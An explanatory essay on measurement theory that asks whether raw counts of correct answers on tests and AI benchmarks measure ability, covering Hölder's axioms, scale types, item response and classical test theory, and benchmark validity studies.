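# Is a raw test score a measurement? Counting correct answers for people and AI systems

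## What counting, measuring and magnitude mean

A raw score is the number of questions a test taker answers correctly. Schools give pupils raw scores in arithmetic and reading. AI developers report them for their systems, usually as a percentage of the questions in a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. In both settings, readers tend to treat the count as an amount of something the test taker has, such as arithmetic ability or programming skill. Physicists, psychologists and philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about when it is justified to interpret a number this way.

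Suppose one AI system answers 60 of 100 programming questions correctly and another answers 40. These counts describe one run of one test, but most readers will want to draw conclusions about programming ability from them. They might conclude three things, each of which assumes more than the one before: that the first system is the better programmer, that it is better by 20 units, so its lead equals the lead a third system with 80 correct answers would have over it, and that it is one and a half times as good as the second.

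An item is one question or task, scored 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The raw score is the sum of these item scores. It is used as evidence of an attribute, which is the property that interests the tester, such as arithmetic ability or coding capability. A magnitude is a particular degree or amount of an attribute. For example, length is an attribute, and a particular plank's length of two metres is a magnitude of it.

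The raw score is sound as a count of answers. Sixty correct answers are 20 more than 40, and one and a half times as many. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, classify counting as an absolute scale, which means that the collection alone fixes the number, with no choice of unit like the choice between years and months for age. The difficulty starts when the count is used as a measure of ability. The statistician Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, discusses a close parallel, the use of the amount of food a subject eats as a measure of hunger. The weight of the food is a sound physical measurement, but a subject who ate twice as much was not necessarily twice as hungry, because the logarithm of the amount would serve equally well as an index of hunger and would give a different ratio. Hand concludes that the amount eaten can at best be used to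 rank subjects by hunger. The number of correct answers may be related to ability in roughly the same way.

### Magnitudes that add and magnitudes that do not

Lay a two-metre rod and a three-metre rod end to end, and together they reach exactly as far as a five-metre rod. Length is an additive magnitude, also known as an extensive one: it adds when someone joins the things that have it. Luce and Suppes write the condition as

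f(a ∘ b) = f(a) + f(b)

where a ∘ b is the object made by joining a and b, and f gives each object its number. The equation holds only because rods behave in certain ways, and a person with no ruler could check most of them. The joined length must not depend on which rod comes first, or on how one groups three rods. Adding the same rod to a longer and a shorter one must leave the longer one ahead. A rod joined to a copy of itself must be longer than the rod alone, and enough copies of a short rod must eventually outreach any long one. Repeating one rod over and over also produces the equally spaced marks of a ruler, which is where a unit of length comes from.

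If you pour a cup of water at 40 degrees into another cup of water at 40 degrees, you get two cups of water at 40 degrees. The volume doubles because volume is additive. The temperature stays the same because it is an intensive magnitude, which can be higher or lower but does not add when things are combined. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) defines an extensive quantity as one whose magnitude is "additive for subsystems" (*extensive quantity*, 2025) and an intensive quantity as one whose magnitude is "independent of the extent of the system" (*intensive quantity*, 2014).

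Whether the numbers assigned to objects add depends on how the objects are joined. In an example Hand borrows from the philosopher Brian Ellis, two rods are set at right angles instead of in a line, and the rod that closes the triangle counts as the result of joining them. Rods of 3 and 4 then make a rod of 5, so the lengths don't add but their squares do (9 + 16 = 25). Electrical components are a less contrived example, since their resistances add when they are connected in series and their conductances add when they are connected in parallel.

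If someone answers 35 questions correctly on one half of a test and 25 on the other, the counts add up to 60. This addition combines two sets of answers, but it doesn't establish what combining two degrees of ability would mean, or whether any operation could do that.

An intensive magnitude can still be a measurable quantity. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, Michell (1997) points out that temperature and density are accepted quantities even though joining warm or dense bodies doesn't reveal their additive structure. That structure lies among the magnitudes themselves. The step from 20 to 50 degrees consists of the step from 20 to 30 and the step from 30 to 50. Physicists established this indirectly, through theories that link temperature to things they could observe. So temperature can be measured even though two cups don't add up to 80 degrees,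 and a similar failure would not by itself be an argument against measuring ability.

### Three meanings of measurement

The classical definition of measurement is the oldest still in use. On this view, which Michell defends, to measure is to find or estimate the ratio of a magnitude to a unit of the same attribute. A plank is two metres long because the ratio of its length to one metre is 2. The numbers are ratios that already exist in the world, and the measurer discovers them.

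Such ratios exist only if the attribute is quantitative, and Michell follows the mathematician Otto Hölder's 1901 work in setting out the conditions for that. Any two magnitudes are either equal or differ by a third magnitude of the same attribute. When magnitudes add up to a larger one, their order and grouping don't matter. Between any two different magnitudes lies another, and the sequence has no gaps. Hölder proved that, given this structure, every magnitude has a definite ratio to any chosen unit. Michell argues that whether a psychological attribute has this structure is an empirical hypothesis that may be false, so a scientist who wants to measure the attribute has to investigate the hypothesis before building instruments.

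If 60 on the programming test were a classical measurement of programming ability, there would be a unit of programming ability and the first system would have 60 of them. The score, however, is in units of correct answers. To treat it as a measurement of ability, a tester would need evidence that the ability is quantitative, which is disputed for psychological attributes generally, and a reason to think that every correct answer marks an equal amount of it.

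Under the representational definition, to measure is to assign numbers that mirror observed relations among objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes this as a mapping from an empirical structure, such as rods with the relations "longer than" and "laid end to end", to a numerical one, such as the real numbers with "greater than" and addition. Luce and Suppes treat two problems about such mappings as mathematical work. The existence problem is to find which facts about the objects, stated as axioms, guarantee that a faithful mapping is possible. The uniqueness problem is to find how much freedom remains in choosing the numbers if the mapping must be faithful. For rods, the axioms are the facts about joining and comparing given above, and the only freedom is the choice of unit.

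A raw score can sometimes meet part of this demand. Suppose one system solves 60 items and another solves 40. If the first solved every item the second did, and 20 more, anyone can observe that relation in the answer sheets, and the order of the totals matches it. If the second solved 15 items that the first failed, neither system solved everything the other did, so we need some other support for the ranking. To justify the size of the lead, we also need an observed relation between differences, which the arithmetic of the totals would then reflect. Physical joining can provide such a relation, as can conjoint measurement, which tests for additive structure from the order of combined effects.

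The third definition comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who was trying to settle a dispute over whether human sensation can be measured. The British Association for the Advancement of Science had appointed a committee to decide the question in 1932. The committee debated measurement for seven years and used a scale of loudness as a concrete example for its final report in 1940, but its 19 members still could not agree. One member held that any law relating the strength of a sensation to the strength of its stimulus was meaningless until somebody explained what adding sensations meant. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) argued that the real disagreement was about the meaning of the word "measurement". Paraphrasing the physicist Norman Campbell, he defined measurement in the broadest sense as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules".

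The raw score meets this criterion because a rule assigns each test taker the number of its correct answers. But the numbers on football players' shirts also meet it, as Stevens acknowledged, since they follow the rule that no two players share one. We can therefore infer very little about ability from the fact that a score meets the criterion. Metrologists, the specialists in physical measurement, are stricter. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.1 measurement*, an entry in their official vocabulary, allows the "counting of entities" but excludes properties that have no magnitude.

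Michell thinks the breadth of Stevens's definition did harm. In the psychology library of a major European university, he found 44 books that defined measurement. Thirty-nine followed Stevens's pattern, and none came close to the classical definition. He argues that a psychologist who learns from such books will think that inventing a scoring procedure is enough, and won't notice that there was a hypothesis to test. Stevens, for his part, argued that the theory gives physical addition too much prominence, and that with three suitably built balances one could make a set of standard weights without ever placing two weights in the same pan. That is a good reason to stop requiring physical joining, but it doesn't show that a consistent rule for assigning numerals is enough to support the claims people make with the numbers.

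A tester can also avoid the problem by defining the attribute as whatever the test procedure yields. Hand describes this as an operational theory of measurement, in which the attribute has no existence beyond the procedure. "Programming ability" would then mean the number of correct answers on these 100 items, and the first system would have one and a half times as much of it. But a second test with different items would define a second attribute. Hand is more tolerant of this than many critics, because a number defined this way can still be useful if it predicts other things well. Anyone who claims that a system is good at programming in general has to show that the score does predict them.

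### Scales, and the changes they survive

Stevens counted almost any rule for assigning numbers as measurement, then sorted the resulting scales into four types by how much information their numbers carry. To classify a scale, he asked how much one could change its numbers and still use them for the same purpose. Shirt numbers form a nominal scale, because one can change them freely as long as different players keep different numbers. The other three types matter more for test scores.

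| Scale | Changes that lose no information | What carries meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any change that keeps the order | order | mineral hardness, ranked 1 to 10 |
| Interval | multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | order and the relative size of differences | Celsius temperature |
| Ratio | multiplying by a positive constant | order, differences and ratios | length, Kelvin temperature |

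Temperature illustrates the distinction between the last two. Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts 60 and 40 degrees Celsius to 140 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. The ratio of the readings falls from 1.5 to about 1.35, although the temperatures are the same. Both scales place their zero by convention, so ratios of their readings depend partly on that convention. Equal differences remain equal on both scales. The steps from 20 to 40 and from 40 to 60 degrees Celsius are each 36 degrees in Fahrenheit. The Kelvin scale starts from absolute zero, the lower limit of temperature, so ratios of its readings are meaningful. The same two temperatures are about 333 and 313 kelvins, a ratio of 1.06.

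The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale, but temperature is an intensive quantity. Combining two cups of water at 313 kelvin gives more water, still at 313 kelvin. Whether a quantity adds when objects are combined is a separate question from what type of scale its numbers form, although writers have often confused the two. Stevens dropped the words "intensive" and "extensive" from his classification for that reason, having found that people applied "intensive" to both ordinal and interval scales and "extensive" to both interval and ratio scales.

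Which comparisons the scores support between the two programming systems depends on which row of the table describes the raw score when it stands for ability. According to Stevens, if the numbers work just as well after squaring, the scale is not even an interval scale. Squaring turns 60 and 40 into 3,600 and 1,600. If the totals show only the order of the two systems in ability, the squared numbers work equally well. The first system still ranks higher, but the ratio between the scores changes from 1.5 to 2.25, so neither ratio shows how many times as good it is. On an interval scale, the lead of a system with 80 correct answers over one with 60 would equal the lead of 60 over 40, but the figure of 20 would still depend on an arbitrary unit. Saying that the first system is one and a half times as good as the second would require a ratio scale.

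The count of correct answers does not determine which row applies, because any change to the number would make it wrong as a count. Stevens classed the familiar intelligence scales as ordinal scales meant to approximate interval ones.

### A model of a single answer

Most attempts to get beyond the raw total start from the single item. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for educational tests, treats ability as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that the model assumes lies behind the answers. In the version that matters most for AI benchmarks, the chance of a correct answer is

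P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Difficulty is a property of the item and lies on the same scale as ability. When the two are equal the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. The factor a, the item's discrimination, sets how steeply success rises with ability around that point.

The formula looks simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The natural logarithm of the odds is the log-odds, and the model makes it a straight-line function of ability:

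log-odds = a(ability − difficulty)

When a test taker of ability 1 attempts an item of difficulty 0 and discrimination a = 1, the log-odds of success are 1, the odds are about 2.72 to 1, and the chance of success is 0.73. On an item of difficulty 2 with the same discrimination, the log-odds fall to −1 and the chance to 0.27. On the item of difficulty 0, the chance rises to 0.88 at ability 2 and 0.95 at ability 3. Equal steps in ability add less and less to the chance of success as it nears 1. If this item had a discrimination of 2, the chance would be 0.88 at ability 1 and 0.12 at ability −1, instead of 0.73 and 0.27, so the item would separate the two test takers more sharply.

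Suppose, unrealistically, that all 100 programming items in the opening case have difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, and that the two systems' chances of success on each item are exactly 0.6 and 0.4. On this scale, their abilities are about 0.41 and −0.41, a gap of about 0.81. The better system's ability isn't "one and a half times" the other's, because one is positive and the other negative. The scale's zero and unit are conventions, as they are for Celsius temperatures. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predicted chances the same, and so does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination.

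The resemblance depends on the assumption that differences in ability are quantities. The formula already relies on this assumption when it subtracts difficulty from ability, so the number it produces is not independent evidence for it. Hand suggests that "construct" would be a better name than "latent variable", because such a variable is defined only by its relations to the observed answers. A classical theorist would read the same number as an estimate of a real quantity, and would need evidence that the quantity exists.

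The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, is a special case of the formula that is important in the argument over raw scores. It gives every item the same discrimination, which Baker (2002) sets at 1 in *Basics of Item Response Theory*, and lets only difficulty vary. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set out both this model and the version in which discrimination varies, with language models as the test takers and benchmark questions as the items. They note that even when discrimination varies, a test taker with higher ability has a higher predicted chance of answering each item correctly. Both versions therefore assume that no item can favour the weaker system, which is a strong assumption about two programs that may have learned from different data.

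A tester can check whether items discriminate equally. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted item response models to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, counting the safe response as correct. Statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight. Within each benchmark, the fitted discrimination values varied roughly tenfold, although a raw score counts every item as one point.

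## Stating what the score is supposed to measure

Before anyone can check whether a score measures something, they have to write down what it is supposed to measure. People use a score of 60 out of 100 on a programming test to support at least four different claims about an AI system:

- **Item claim:** the system answered 60 of these 100 questions correctly.
- **Domain claim:** it would answer about 60% of the questions correctly in some larger, defined set, such as short Python exercises of a certain kind.
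- **Ability claim:** it has a certain degree of programming ability, and that ability produced its answers.
- **Practical claim:** it can do a job that matters outside the test, such as fixing bugs in a company's software.

The item claim needs only a record of the answers and a rule for marking them. The domain claim also needs a description of the larger set and some reason to think that these 100 questions represent it. The ability claim involves an attribute that nobody can observe directly. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, follows the psychologist Denny Borsboom in requiring that the attribute exist and that differences in it cause differences in the scores. The practical claim adds that performance carries over to working conditions, where instructions may be vague and the work isn't divided into separate questions.

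A company might find that test scores predict how many bugs a system fixes, and rely on that without claiming that the scores measure programming ability. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) discusses the view that benchmarks should predict outcomes in this way, including deployment failures and user satisfaction. The company then needs evidence that the prediction holds, and if the work changes, it has no explanation for why the prediction should still hold.

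Extra data strengthens some of these claims and not others. Stanford AIMS Lab imagines a coding benchmark with questions copied from a popular tutorial site. The rankings barely change between two runs, but the top systems are the ones that trained on that site and memorised the solutions. A thousand more questions from the same site would make the estimate for the domain claim more precise without strengthening the ability claim.

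### Counting and measuring

A count of correct answers can be accurate without measuring anything else. Someone who calls 100 coin tosses and gets 60 right has a score of exactly 60, but nobody should conclude that this person has a moderate ability to predict coin tosses.

Cooper and Humphry (2012) argue in *The ontological distinction between units and entities* that science should keep counting and measuring entirely separate. Six electrons are a collection of things, while 6.22 kilograms is a magnitude of a continuous quantity, mass. Counting produces natural numbers, but measuring produces real numbers, because the ratio of a magnitude to its unit can fall anywhere on a continuous range. They base the distinction on Hölder's axioms, which Michell also uses as the conditions for a quantitative attribute.

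*Continuous quantity and unit; their centrality to measurement* (Cooper and Fisher, 2011) gives the example of a length of 5 metres, which is also 500 centimetres or 5,000 millimetres. A continuous quantity such as length can always be stated in a smaller unit, which gives a larger number, but the smallest unit for a count is one entity. Even an amount of a substance, which chemists state in moles, cannot be divided further than a single atom or molecule. Likewise, sixty correct answers are also six groups of ten, but there is no unit smaller than one answer.

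Some philosophers reject the division between counting and measuring. *Counting as a Type of Measuring* starts from the observation that when there are two and a half bagels on a table, it is false that there are exactly two. Familiar accounts of counting have trouble explaining this, and the paper concludes that counting involves a measure function of its own. If that is right, a raw score does measure how many answers are correct, but that is still only the item claim.

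The American psychometrician Benjamin Wright objected to counts for a different reason. Wright and Stone (1999), in *Turning Scores into Measures*, accept that counts have a real zero, "none", and a unit of "one more", but argue that the events counted are particular and uneven, so one more correct answer may imply a small step in the attribute or a large one. Wright and Linacre (1989), in *The Differences Between Scores and Measures*, give the example of timing a patient who walks across a room. The number of seconds is not a linear measure of the patient's mobility. To build one, researchers would have to time patients of varying mobility over various distances and then check whether the times fit a single linear scale.

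This example goes further than Cooper and Humphry's argument, because time is a continuous quantity with a good unit and still doesn't measure mobility directly. So the problem with a raw score can't be only that it is a whole number, since a test scored in fractions would have the same problem. Wright and his co-authors regard the Rasch model as necessary and sufficient for turning counts into measures. That is a much stronger claim than the complaint that raw scores aren't measures, because the model is based on the assumption that ability is a quantity.

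Official metrology treats counts as quantities. JCGM's *quantity of dimension one*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology, classes numbers of entities as quantities of dimension one, meaning that no base quantity such as length or time enters into their dimension. Its examples include the number of turns in a coil and the number of molecules in a sample. Electropedia's *number of entities* (2010), from the electrical engineers' vocabulary, covers "objects or events individually identified", and correct answers seem to qualify. BIPM's brochure on the International System of Units (SI) gives counts the unit one. The draft fourth edition of the metrology vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), keeps this treatment. It also still treats properties that can only be put in order as measurable quantities, although it defines no differences or ratios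 for them.

Two international committees of metrologists held an online workshop on counting in March 2023, and the *Report of the CCU/CCQM Workshop* (2023) records that the field had reached no consensus on how to define or describe counted quantities. One speaker, Alessandro Balsamo of Italy's metrology institute, distinguished how people obtain a number from the kind of quantity it describes. The number of people on an aircraft is countable, and staff can count them at the gate. The number of identical parts in a batch is also countable, but one can find it by weighing one part and then the whole batch. Length is not countable, but an interferometer measures it by counting the bright and dark fringes that light waves make when they overlap.

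The interferometer is a good example of counting used to measure. It works because physicists know that each fringe stands for the same length. Cooper and Fisher can accept this because they follow the philosopher Karel Berka in treating the counting of equal units as an auxiliary step within measurement. Counting correct answers could play the same part in measuring ability if a tester had a comparable reason to think that each correct answer stood for an equal amount of ability, but the count itself doesn't provide that reason.

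The workshop did agree that whoever reports a count must describe what they counted. Richard Brown of the UK's National Physical Laboratory gave the example of "number of fish" and asked whether the fish were old, red or sad. For the programming test, the description would include which 100 questions the tester used, what the tester accepted as correct, which tools the system had and how many attempts it got, since 60 correct on the first attempt is a different count from 60 correct on the best of ten.

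### The true score of classical test theory

If the same system takes the same test again, it may well get 57 or 62, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century, deals with this by splitting the observed score in two:

observed score = true score + error

A test taker's true score is their expected score, the average they would get over endless repetitions of the test under the same conditions. This definition doesn't assume a real amount of ability behind the number, although the name "true score" suggests one. The error is the difference between the score on a given occasion and the true score, and it averages zero because the theory defines the true score as the average.

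The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. So if a system has a chance p₁ of answering the first question correctly, p₂ for the next, and so on, then

true score = p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀₀

Suppose that half of the questions are about programming and half about spelling. A system with a 0.9 chance on each programming question and a 0.3 chance on each spelling question has a true score of 45 + 15 = 60. A system with a 0.6 chance on every question has the same true score. The calculation doesn't require programming and spelling to have anything in common. Even the person calling coin tosses has a true score of 50, with no ability at all. The theory therefore doesn't assume a common attribute behind the items. An item response model does, because the same ability appears in its formula for every item.

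Jo and Wilson argue that nearly all current AI evaluations rest on classical test theory, because they report a simple average of correct answers. They add that this average implicitly treats every question as equally informative about capability. Interpreting the average as a degree of capability relies on that assumption, but interpreting it as an expected score on this test does not.

They also identify a problem that is worse for AI systems than for people. The theory treats deviations from the true score as random, but a language model's answers can shift systematically with the phrasing of a question, the text before it and the settings that control the model's randomness. A tester who runs one wording a thousand times gets a very good estimate of the expected score for that wording, but another wording may have a different expected score.

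### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) as AI 800-3. The document addresses the gap between the item claim and the domain claim by separating two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, which is close to a true score expressed as a percentage. Generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the benchmark, so a claim about it is a domain claim.

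Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can have the same best estimate but very different uncertainty. Suppose a system gives the same answers on every run and gets 60 of 100 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy is 60%, with no uncertainty. Its generalized accuracy is uncertain, because it might have gotten 55 or 66 right on another 100 questions of the same kind. The standard error, a common measure of this uncertainty, is the standard deviation of the item scores, here about 0.49, divided by the square root of the number of questions, which is 10. That gives a standard error of about 0.049 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 50% to 70%. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, explains that this calculation is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy.

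The researchers tested 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks. They observed that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A leaderboard can therefore correctly show which model did better on its questions without providing good evidence about which would do better on similar ones.

The report recommends generalized linear mixed models, a family of statistical models that estimate a latent capability for each AI system and a difficulty for each question, much as item response theory does. These models gave narrower intervals but required more assumptions. They also revealed patterns that can't be seen in an average. One set of AI systems averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on a task about whether logical arguments are valid. On the table problems,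 the systems were more consistent when given the same question again, but their success varied more from question to question than it did on the logic task.

All these intervals for generalized accuracy depend on what counts as a "similar" question. They account for chance in which questions were drawn from the larger set, which makes sense if the benchmark resembles a random draw from a set that somebody can describe.

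### What benchmark authors declare

Many benchmarks lack that foundation. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks to see how well their authors had established construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the attribute it is meant to measure. The review began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened out most of those, and 29 experts chose and assessed the final set.

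Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for even part of their questions, and 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get. The reviewers illustrate the risk of using convenient data with AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to be easy to work with by hand, so success on them is weak evidence about arithmetic with large numbers.

Support for ability claims was mixed. Authors defined what they meant to test in 78.2% of cases, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. In 61.2% of cases the target combined several abilities, which makes a single total hard to interpret. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. For practical claims, fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world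 tasks.

These percentages are approximate. Most articles had one main reviewer, and on the 46 that two people reviewed separately, agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The review also left out benchmarks that AI companies released outside conferences, some of them influential.

Bean and colleagues apply their checklist to GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems, and find it generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics. They are less confident in it as evidence of logical reasoning, since its creators say the problems also demand reading comprehension, and nobody has separated the two skills. Even the claim that it tests mathematics needs care, since performance dropped significantly on a new set of similar problems written by other researchers, probably because the models' training data included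 the original questions.

Jo and Wilson propose that evaluators report and justify their modelling choices in an "Evaluation Card". Evaluators would state what a higher score should mean, whether the tasks call on separate skills, and which sources of variation, such as phrasing or settings, they averaged over or held fixed. They would also repeat the analysis under other plausible theories of capability and report where the conclusions change.

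To show that the choice matters, they analysed the answers of seven fairly small open-source models on eight tasks under four theories. Plain averages and item response theory mostly ranked the models alike. But one model was equally accurate on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, and item response theory gave it a lower ability on the sarcasm task, where the questions were easier. Results differed more between two theories that divide capability into skills. One had no separate skill for world knowledge, so poor results on film recommendations could only lower a model's estimated social reasoning. The other included world knowledge as a skill, and its estimates of social reasoning from the same answers were markedly higher.

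The card makes the claim specific enough for somebody else to challenge, though it can't show which of those theories is right, and Jo and Wilson say that none is strictly better than the rest. An entry such as "average accuracy on these 100 questions, one wording each, first attempt" would also make it obvious when a press release describes the result as programming ability.

### The operationalist reply

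Someone who holds the operational theory that Hand describes would say most of this is unnecessary. If a score measures whatever the test tests, the item claim and the ability claim are the same, and counting correct answers establishes both. Jo and Wilson discuss a related view among engineers, who value benchmarks as quick, standardised tools and can tolerate some ambiguity about what they measure, as long as the scores track later performance or developers' intuitions.

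For some purposes this is reasonable. A developer who has changed one component of a system and wants to know whether it now solves more of the same 100 questions doesn't need a theory of ability. Jo and Wilson agree that such uses are legitimate, but point out that even this developer has to decide which changes in the score to treat as noise.

This view causes problems once there is a second test, because that test defines a second attribute. If a system scores 60 on one programming test and 45 on another, an operationalist can't say that the second test demands more of the same ability. If the tests rank two systems in opposite orders, the rankings don't conflict, because each system is ahead on a different attribute. Replacing five faulty questions also creates a new attribute, so last year's scores and this year's describe different properties. Nor can an operationalist fault the benchmark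 copied from a tutorial site, since the systems that memorised the solutions do have more of the attribute it defines.

Operationalists can recover some of this from correlations between tests. If scores on two tests rise and fall together across many systems, a score on one helps predict the score on the other. But that finding covers only those two tests and those systems, and someone would have to establish it again for every new test. The natural explanation for the correlation is that both tests depend on programming ability, and anyone who gives that explanation is making the ability claim after all.

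## Deciding whether an ability is additive, intensive or only ordered

Anyone who credits an AI system with a certain degree of programming ability assumes that the ability comes in degrees, but those degrees don't necessarily have sizes. Lengths can be added together, while for temperatures only the differences can. Some attributes may have degrees that are only ordered. If programming ability is one of them, no test could measure how much better one system is than another, because no such amount would exist.

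### Hölder's conditions

Otto Hölder's 1901 paper, which Michell and Ernst translated in *The Axioms of Quantity and the Theory of Measurement* (1996), describes the structure an attribute must have for the ratio of any two of its magnitudes to be a number. Hölder began with seven axioms. In the table, a, b, c and x stand for magnitudes such as lengths, and the plus sign joins magnitudes, not numbers.

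| Condition | In symbols | For rods |
|---|---|---|
| Order | exactly one of a = b, a > b, b > a | of two rods side by side, one is longer or they match |
| No smallest magnitude | for every a there is a smaller one | one can always imagine a shorter rod |
| Sums | any a and b have a definite sum a + b | two rods laid end to end span a definite length |
| Positivity | a + b > a and a + b > b | the joined rods outreach either one alone |
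| Differences | if a < b, then a + x = b for some x | some piece exactly fills the gap between two rods |
| Associativity | (a + b) + c = a + (b + c) | grouping three rods differently changes nothing |
| Continuity | if every magnitude in a lower class is less than every one in an upper class, and the two classes cover all magnitudes, some magnitude marks the boundary | the sequence of lengths has no gaps |

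Some familiar properties of length are missing from this list because Hölder proved them from the axioms. For example, there is no largest magnitude, because a + a is always larger than a.

The Archimedean property, that enough copies of a small magnitude a will exceed any larger magnitude b, is harder to prove. Hölder assumed the opposite and derived a contradiction. If no number of copies of a exceeds b, the magnitudes that some multiple of a does exceed form a lower class, and all the others form an upper class. By continuity there is a boundary between the two classes, and no multiple of a can reach it. Subtracting slightly less than a from the boundary gives a magnitude in the lower class, so some multiple of a exceeds that magnitude. Adding one more copy of a takes that multiple past the boundary, which is impossible.

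Commutativity, a + b = b + a, follows from the Archimedean property. Hölder chose a tiny magnitude c and counted how many copies of it fit into a and into b. The two counts add to the same total in either order, so a + b and b + a can differ by at most about two copies of c. Since c can be as small as one likes, they must be equal. Michell's shorter list of conditions, described earlier, assumes commutativity.

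Given these properties, comparing and joining are enough to produce a number. For example, five diagonals of a square laid end to end are longer than seven of its sides, so the ratio of diagonal to side is more than 7/5. Twelve diagonals are shorter than seventeen sides, so the ratio is less than 17/12. Longer lines narrow the range further, and Hölder showed that such comparisons always determine exactly one real number, which here is the square root of 2.

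Length meets these conditions well but not perfectly. Michell points out that people can check the rules about order and grouping only for lengths they can handle, and that nobody can test continuity directly. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, add that rods join properly only on a flat platform, and every platform is finite. Physical comparisons also reveal only approximate equality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so one rod may seem to match a second, and the second a third, even though the first and third visibly differ.

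Scientists treat length as a continuous quantity because that theory works extremely well, even though they can't directly prove every axiom behind it. It would be unfair to demand such proof before accepting that an ability is a quantity. It would also be a mistake to reject the idea because a score on a 100-question test moves in whole steps and stops at 100, since the ability behind the score might not have those limits.

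### Joining tests, people and attempts

A pupil who gets 7 answers right on one test and 5 on another has 12 right in total, whichever test comes first. This differs from joining rods, where the objects being joined are the ones that have length. Here the tests are joined, but the ability belongs to the one pupil who takes them both.

Combining test takers would be closer to combining rods. Suppose two people each solve 7 of the same 20 problems, and the pair gets credit for every problem that at least one of them solved. The pair scores 7 if both solved the same 7 problems, 11 if they had three solved problems in common, and 14 only if they had none in common. So a pair's score is not generally the sum of its members' scores.

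Pair scores break Hölder's condition that the sum of two magnitudes depends only on those magnitudes. Replacing a rod with another of the same length leaves the joined length unchanged, but replacing one partner with another who also scored 7 may change the pair's score. Real pairs are even less predictable, because one partner can talk the other out of a correct answer.

Percent correct does not add even when the tester combines tests. A pupil who gets 70% on each of two tests of equal length gets 70% overall, much as two cups of water at 40 degrees make two cups at 40 degrees. A pupil who gets 80% on one and 40% on the other gets 60% overall. Narens and Luce illustrate this kind of averaging with two gases mixed in fixed proportions, whose final temperature is a weighted average.

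Averaging fails positivity, because averaging two equal magnitudes gives the same magnitude, not a larger one. It also fails associativity, because the result depends on which pair is averaged first. Averaging 80 and 40 gives 60, and averaging that with 20 gives 40. Averaging 40 and 20 first gives 30, and averaging that with 80 gives 55.

Percent correct resembles density because both are ratios. Density is mass divided by volume, and percent correct is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions. This doesn't show that the ability is an intensive quantity, since the percentage of coin tosses a person calls correctly is the same kind of ratio and doesn't reflect any ability.

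AI systems allow another kind of joining, because a developer can run the same system on the same question many times. Suppose a system has a 0.3 chance of writing a program that passes some automatic checks, and the developer runs it twice and counts the question as solved if either program passes. If the attempts are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.51. Adding 0.3 and 0.3 gives 0.60, which is too high because probabilities add only for events that can't happen together. Here both attempts can succeed, and the sum counts the 0.09 chance of that twice.

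There is a related number that does add. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, it is

−ln(1 − p)

or minus the natural logarithm of the chance of failure. The chances of failure multiply when attempts are independent, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. For p = 0.3 the number is about 0.357. Two attempts give 0.713, which corresponds to the correct chance of 0.51. If another system with a 0.5 chance then makes an attempt, it contributes 0.693, and it would have contributed the same amount by going first. Every attempt with some chance of success increases the total, which has no upper limit even though p can't exceed 1. On paper, this is an additive quantity in Hölder's sense.

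The ability stops being additive when the attempts are not independent. A model that misreads a question once may well misread it again. In the extreme case, a 0.3 chance of success could mean that the model always solves three out of ten wordings of the question and never solves the other seven. A second attempt at the same wording would then always give the same result as the first.

The number also applies to only one question. Suppose system A has a 0.3 chance on one question and a 0.1 chance on another, while system B's chances are 0.51 and 0.12. One attempt by B is equivalent to two by A on the first question, but to only about 1.2 on the second. So the claim that B has twice A's ability holds only for the first question. If the ratio were the same across a large and varied set of questions, it would be much better evidence of a common quantity.

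### Quantities without joining

Ability does not seem to add up when we combine the people or systems that have it, but neither does temperature, which is still a quantity. Philosophers took a long time to accept that such attributes could be quantities.

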